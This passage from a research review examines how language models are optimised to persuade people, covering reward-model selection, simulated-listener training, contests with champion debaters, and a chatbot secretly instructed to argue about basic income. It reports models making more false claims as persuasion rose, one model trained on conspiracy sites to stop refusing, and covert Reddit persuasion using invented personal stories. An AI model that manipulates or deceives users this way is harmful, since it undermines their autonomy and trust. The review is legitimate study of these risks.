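The ranking also changed somewhat between experiments. The debate prompt ranked first in the opening round of conversations, which covered ten issues and included many small models. In the third experiment, which used only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, deep canvassing did 3.5 points worse than the plain instruction. These models could produce many more facts, so they may have lost more by spending their turns listening.

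Deep canvassing may still work when people do it, despite its poor results here. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that they tested the strategies only as these models carried them out, and listeners may not feel that a machine has understood them. Participants could also leave after two messages, perhaps before the model had begun to argue. A GPT-4o check of 1,000 conversations indicated that the models mostly used their assigned strategy, but no person rated how well they used it.

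### Choosing replies by predicted opinion change

To optimise replies, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the listener's opinion would eventually move. In the later experiments, they used best-of-N sampling at each turn. The persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

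They also tried imitation. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 9,270 successful conversations, in which listeners had moved further than their initial opinions and backgrounds would predict. The table gives the persuasive effect of each version, in percentage points:

| Model | Neither method | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

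The reward model added 2.32 points on average. Imitation added 0.26, which could easily be chance. With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose Llama's replies, so the whole system was not small.

Unlike the AI judges in most of the debate experiments, this reward model learned from real changes of opinion, and a second experiment tested its choices on new participants. If the model had learned only to favour a quirk that doesn't persuade people, the gain would not have appeared in that experiment.

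Imitation may have failed because successful conversations contain a lot that didn't contribute to their success. Some listeners would have changed their views substantially whatever the model wrote, and a model trained to copy whole conversations also copies the irrelevant parts. The reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful conversations.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment in which 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect. Preference tuning on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments then added almost nothing. But the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so part of the gain from imitation may have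 come from repairing the damage this did to its writing. The preference pairs also came from arguments the model had already imitated, so it had less left to learn from them. Personalised texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones, whereas a single GPT-4o message moved Hackenburg's participants by 6.1 points.

### Optimisation against the best written strategy

The information prompt's gain of 2.29 points is relative to the plain instruction. The reward model's gain of 2.32 points is an average over conversations with many different prompts, so it came on top of whatever the prompts contributed. The two gains are therefore not directly comparable, despite their similar size.

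The second experiment allows a rough comparison between optimisation and written strategies. The imitation-trained models apparently argued without any of the seven strategies, judging by the supplementary design and the participant counts. The larger Llama reached 9.9 points when it was trained this way and the reward model also chose its replies. With neither imitation training nor the reward model, it averaged 7.6 across the eight prompts. The information prompt, the best written strategy, did about 1.6 points better than the average prompt in that experiment, so the untrained model would score about 9.2 with it. For the smaller Llama, the corresponding figures are 9.1 with optimisation and an estimated 7.5 with the information prompt.

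On these estimates, optimisation did at least as well as the best human-written prompt, and perhaps better for the weaker model. The estimates rely on the assumption that the information prompt helped every model equally, which it probably didn't. The optimisation also drew on human strategies, because the models imitated conversations from models following the human-written prompts.

The reward model helped frontier models much less. It made no detectable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a combined estimate of 0.63. The third experiment also shows how much each model gained from the information prompt, here compared with the average of the other seven prompts:

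| Model | Gain from reward model | Gain from information prompt | Claims per conversation, other prompts / information | Accurate claims, other prompts / information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3 / 11 | 90% / 84% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 9 / 28 | 78% / 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 8 / 22 | 82% / 72% |
| Grok 3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 13 / 35 | 73% / 45% |

For each of these models, a written instruction to use facts increased persuasion several times as much as choosing the best of 20 replies did. The study's most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal information about the listener had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 15.5 for GPT-4.5 with the information prompt. Personal information added only 0.43 points on average, which is surprisingly little if people need very different arguments.

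### Too little variety to choose from

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reward model helped frontier models less because their replies were too similar. Suppose the scores of a model's possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *N* replies will then, on average, beat a typical reply by

- 1.63*σ* for *N* = 12
- 1.87*σ* for *N* = 20
- 3.24*σ* for *N* = 1,000

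If one model's replies vary half as much as another's, selecting the best reply helps it half as much, and it would need about 1,000 candidates to match the other model's gain from 12. Best-of-N therefore works poorly on a model that keeps writing roughly the same reply.

Frontier models may also have had less room to improve if their ordinary replies already contained most of what the reward model favoured. The reward model's unfamiliarity with their replies is a less likely explanation, because many of its training conversations came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, which gained the least in the third experiment.

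The design restricted variety further because all the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same prompt. If that prompt called for deep canvassing, the reward model could pick the best deep-canvassing reply but couldn't switch to one written under the information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their result a lower bound. The models chose strategies poorly when they were free to use any of them, but a reward model that could choose across prompts might learn when each strategy works.

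### More facts or better ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to information density. Across the eight prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, and for 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

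The reward model also increased the number of claims, which suggests that optimisation rediscovered a strategy people had already written down. That can't be the whole explanation, though. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

or about 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The rate per claim varied, but even the highest rate for the information prompt in any of the experiments, about 0.41 points, would account for only a fifth of the gain.

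Participants' ratings of how much they had learned explain more of the reward model's gain. They gave these ratings after each conversation, and each extra point on the 100-point scale was associated with 0.40 points of opinion change. The reward model raised the rating by 3.28 points, which would correspond to 1.3 points of persuasion, or more than half of its gain. It may have selected facts that were more relevant or new to the listener, so that a similar number of claims taught people more. But the causation could run the other way, since people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something.

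Other results suggest that the number of claims matters less than their content. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction but was 0.9 points less persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok 3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5. Adding claims also had diminishing returns. The information prompt gained about 0.41 points per added claim in the first experiment's second round of conversations, compared with 0.16 in the third experiment, where it added far more claims.

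The reward model thus seems to have done more than add facts, but it is unclear whether it led to any new arguments. It may have favored replies containing a telling fact that the persuader would usually have left out, which could amount to a new argument about that issue, or it may only have favored clearer or friendlier wording of a familiar argument. Other researchers can't check because the conversation logs aren't public, to protect the participants' privacy.

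### What happened to accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims for all four models in the third experiment, most of all for Grok 3. On the Llama models, the reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation improved accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't significantly improve persuasion. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 had the largest effect of any training, raising persuasion by 3.5 points and lowering accuracy by 12.5 points, though OpenAI has not made public what it changed.

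The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy had two exceptions, so it is not inevitable. In the third experiment, the reward model made frontier models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. The larger Llama was no more persuasive when told to invent information than when given the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, too, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

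*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, offers a plausible explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to less reliable claims. Optimising for persuasion could then increase the number of falsehoods even though no one rewards them.

Self-play debate might favour fewer and safer factual claims, because every doubtful claim gives the opponent something to attack. Only the participant could challenge Grok 3's 35 claims, and most participants couldn't check them during a nine-minute conversation. But in a debate, the opponent would have to know which claims were false, and the judge would have to believe the correction, which Carro and colleagues' human judges often failed to do.

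### Reinforcement learning on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning needs far more listener judgments than a survey can easily supply. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* replaced the human listener with a model. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama, using about 2,700 claims from debate websites and earlier persuasion experiments. The listener rated its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition (1) to strong support (7), and the persuader's reward was the change in that rating.

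The researchers then tested the persuader on that listener and on two others it had not met in training. The table gives the average change in position before and after training with one of the two learning algorithms they tried:

| Listener | One message, before / after | Three rounds, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 / 1.45 | 1.34 / 1.67 |
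| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.86 |

Training made the persuader more effective with all three listeners, so it had learned more than a trick that worked on one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than training. A single message from the untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.21 points and had no effect on Llama, while training never added more than 0.33 points.

The researchers report that the trained persuader included more information and qualified its claims more carefully, though they support this with examples instead of a count. When they classified messages from smaller and larger models, the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and the impact of a proposal, all of which a debate coach would recognise. Optimisation seems to have led mainly to more or better use of information, with both simulated and real listeners.

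People took part in this experiment only to check the listener's reactions. Forty-five participants read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama listener and generally rated the listener's changes of position as reasonable, though a person might have reacted differently. Nobody measured whether the trained persuader's messages changed human minds, and Chen and colleagues found that models were poor stand-ins for human listeners.

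A stronger experiment would use reinforcement learning to train a persuader against a reward model like Hackenburg's, then test it on new people. That test would be essential because the persuader might learn to exploit the reward model.

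## Language models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The 2025 experiments on British politics compared language models with one another but not with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. The models beat every group of people they faced, including champion debaters. But they followed a strategy that people had written down, so their success isn't evidence that self-play discovers better arguments. The study is relevant here mainly because two of its tests suggest what made the models persuasive.

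### The human persuaders

In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or a model arguing for that position and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

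To find good human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to change people's minds, then hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The canvassers they recruited came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and everyone else had to argue the same ones.

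| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

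The top four in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament's best performers also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. This bonus averaged a little over £8.

The 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on the models' average effect across three experiments. In the first experiment, where the debaters and the models competed over the same period, the lead was 6.0 points. No individual matched the models either, as the highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in the first two experiments. The method used for the individual estimates pulls each one towards the average of the person's group, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the models' by a statistically significant margin,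 but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if every person had been exactly as persuasive as the models.

Of the listeners who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

Some features of the set-up probably hurt the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and debaters and canvassers are more used to speaking than typing. The champions also never debated the AI. As in consultancy, each listener heard only one persuader, so the debaters couldn't use their training in rebutting an opponent, and the models never had to defend their case against an expert.

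### Following a written strategy

The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train them for the task. They gave each model a short instruction to persuade by providing information, the strategy they had found most effective in 2025. The models surpassed human experts while following human advice, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which did so without learning from human games.

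That advice may account for much of the models' lead. In the 2025 experiments, the information prompt added as much as 5.0 points to a frontier model's effect. If it helped the newer models by a similar amount, then without it they might have done little better than the debaters. Nobody can tell from this study, because every model in the first three experiments used the same strategy.

Relying on facts did not obviously make people more persuasive. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. The conversations in which they relied mainly on facts were no more persuasive. A debater who takes a minute and a half to write 54 words can't include many facts, so telling debaters to use more may not change much.

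A debater trained by self-play would have to move people by more than about 13 points to show that it had found better arguments than a current model produces from a short human-written instruction.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude again followed a written strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

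Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p, or 3.2 times as much. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Even at the top of that range, Claude's effect would be nearly twice as large.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the study overstates this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. The criticism is fair, since people may treat a £1 bonus they have just received quite differently from a monthly payment out of their own bank account, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the stakes low. The result still shows that the models can affect what people do as well as what they report believing.

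### Coaching the debaters

If the models were winning with better arguments, people might be able to learn them, as Go players have learned from superhuman programs. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by inviting 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions.

The debaters could chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their earlier conversations, which now showed how much each listener's opinion had changed, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then argued about the same issues again.

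Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase from about three. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the models weren't relying on a few superior arguments. The debaters were experts at picking up arguments, they knew which issues would come up, and they had seen the AI's replies. A decisive new argument about one of those issues should have been easy to borrow, even in a 59-word message, just as a Go player can copy a new opening from a program. But the debaters couldn't type a 300-word reply packed with facts, like the AI's, in the time they had.

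The comparison with Go is limited because eight hours of coaching is very little next to the years that professional players have spent with Go programs. The improvement could also plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 points, and 2.5 points would have closed a good part of the gap.

### Slowing the models down

In the second test, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI instead of helping the people. The models had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

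| | Words per message | Turns | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 6.5 | 37 | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 6.4 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 4 to 5 | −4.1 |

Multiplying words per turn by the number of turns gives a rough total for each persuader in a typical conversation: about 1,900 words for an unrestricted model, 350 for a restricted one, and 280 for a coached debater. The models were therefore no more persuasive per word than the debaters. A general-purpose model with a brief instruction still matched champions who had spent 16 paid hours preparing, which is impressive, but this does not suggest that the models had found arguments the champions lacked.

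The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Long messages that arrive instantly may also give listeners less chance to think of objections, regardless of their content. The tight word limit may have kept the models from developing unusual arguments that need several steps. The short critiques in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates carried the same risk.

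Listeners' ratings suggest that the restriction mainly reduced how much information the models conveyed. On 100-point scales, ratings of the strength of the partner's arguments and of how much the listener had learned both fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood the listener felt and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by between 6 and 7 points. The restricted models also seemed more human, so the unrestricted models' persuasiveness evidently did not come from seeming human.

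### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to information density. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was about as good for human persuaders alone and for models alone. The fit uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

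The number of accurate claims fitted less well, with an R² of 0.75. This suggests that false claims persuade too, although with only 13 groups, the difference between the two fits could be partly chance. Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05.

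The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Restricting the models cut their claims from 37 to 12 and their effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. The coached debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted models, so at that rate they should have done more than three points worse, but the two groups tied. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they made up for having fewer in some other way. Across all conversations, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers left out the restricted models.

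Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade better, but they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more. A listener who hears many claims may be more likely to hear the one that matters to them. Or listeners may take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

If most of the effect comes from one claim that happens to suit the listener, self-play could teach a debater to find that claim and persuade people with far fewer words. Some of its best claims might be ones that people had overlooked. If listeners are only responding to the length of the list, training would mostly teach the debater to write more, as it did with the critics in the mathematics debates. Researchers could test this by giving different listeners random selections of equal size from the same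 set of claims. If some selections were much more persuasive than others, that would mean the choice of claims matters.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about the policy positions, five to ten months after taking part, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

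The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. The models' persuasive effect was 14% of its original size and the human persuaders' was 5%, but the human figure is too imprecise to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. If the true remaining human effect were at the top of its plausible range, 1.9 points, it would be about 26% of the original.

In the follow-up, the models' effect had not faded faster than the human one. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so the models' effect probably would have faded faster if their fast, long messages had worked mainly by overwhelming listeners before they could think of objections. The effect that remained also makes it less likely that listeners had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

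### An earlier review that found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies comparing models with people, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09.

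The pooled experiments were quite unlike the 2026 ones. Five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the estimates, participants read a single fixed message instead of having a conversation, and in five of those the message had fewer than 200 words. A model can't outdo a person by writing more in a format like that. The tie is therefore fairly consistent with the later finding that models lose their advantage over experts when they have to write as briefly as people do.

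It is harder to say which of these differences mattered most. About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates was more than chance would produce. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed the model, format and topic together, these factors seemed to explain most of that variation, and conversations persuaded considerably better than single messages. But the analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. It also estimates that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. All the GPT-3 estimates came from single messages and all the Claude estimates from conversations, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the format.

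### Getting people to listen

Several writers argued in autumn 2026 that results like these provide little evidence about persuasion outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, compared with getting someone's attention and, harder still, changing a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so the modest saving shows how much of a campaign's money goes on reaching people.

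Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that persuasion in the laboratory does not carry over outside it. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied.

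The advertisements are weak evidence about conversational persuasion because viewers can't converse with a video. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most often. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising. An election also has no control group. Democrats could have beaten their polls for many reasons, and a small effect from AI in either direction would be undetectable in the result.

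The text messages are much closer to the experiments, and they support Tadepalli's argument better. Suppose everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points that listeners moved in the laboratory. The average across all the voters the campaign texted would still have been only

0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points

However, campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

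Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached many real people, and some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Those operations used older models to write social media posts, so they too are better evidence about reach than about how persuasive a current model is in conversation.

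Linch accepts that models outperform experts in narrow experiments but rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional. This conflicts with Hackenburg's results less than it seems, because Linch's definition of persuasion also covers building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing ideologies. Experiments have not tested most of these abilities. Linch bases the estimate mainly on an overall impression that AI has had little influence so far.

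Linch also gives the best counterexample. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post arguments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by the same model, it reached only about the 78th. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can underestimate a model. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures changed minds and the second measures rated quality. The posts also freely included false personal claims, such as being a rape victim, so part of their success may have come from invented experience instead of better argument. People who post on ChangeMyView have also already agreed to listen, which Simon and Tadepalli say is missing elsewhere.

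The evidence so far suggests that people do not dismiss an argument just because they know a machine wrote it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a model argued with participants about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. People may resist more when the topic is politics.

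### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the gap between laboratory and everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, and 3,160 American voters used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the study.

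Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention. This happened even though Velez and colleagues had chosen an issue with unusually many chances to come up, and had added economic news and suggested topics to create more.

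But rarity explains only part of it. The hidden instruction raised the share of participants who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, the effect on those who met an argument was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

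Even with this restrained approach, participants who used the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

The experiment doesn't settle how much influence AI could have. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew the study might expose them to persuasion. They also tested hidden persuasion, which differs from a person asking a chatbot for its opinion and discussing the answer at length. Those conversations could have effects closer to the laboratory ones, though they seem uncommon. In one week of September 2026, requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

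The hidden arguments may have worked so poorly, even when people read them, because they were short. The sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Hackenburg's restricted models wrote about 54 words in a single message, and they only matched human experts. A model limited to two or three sentences can't win by supplying more information than a person could. It would need a better argument of the same length. Self-play is supposed to find such arguments, but none of these models had been trained to find them.
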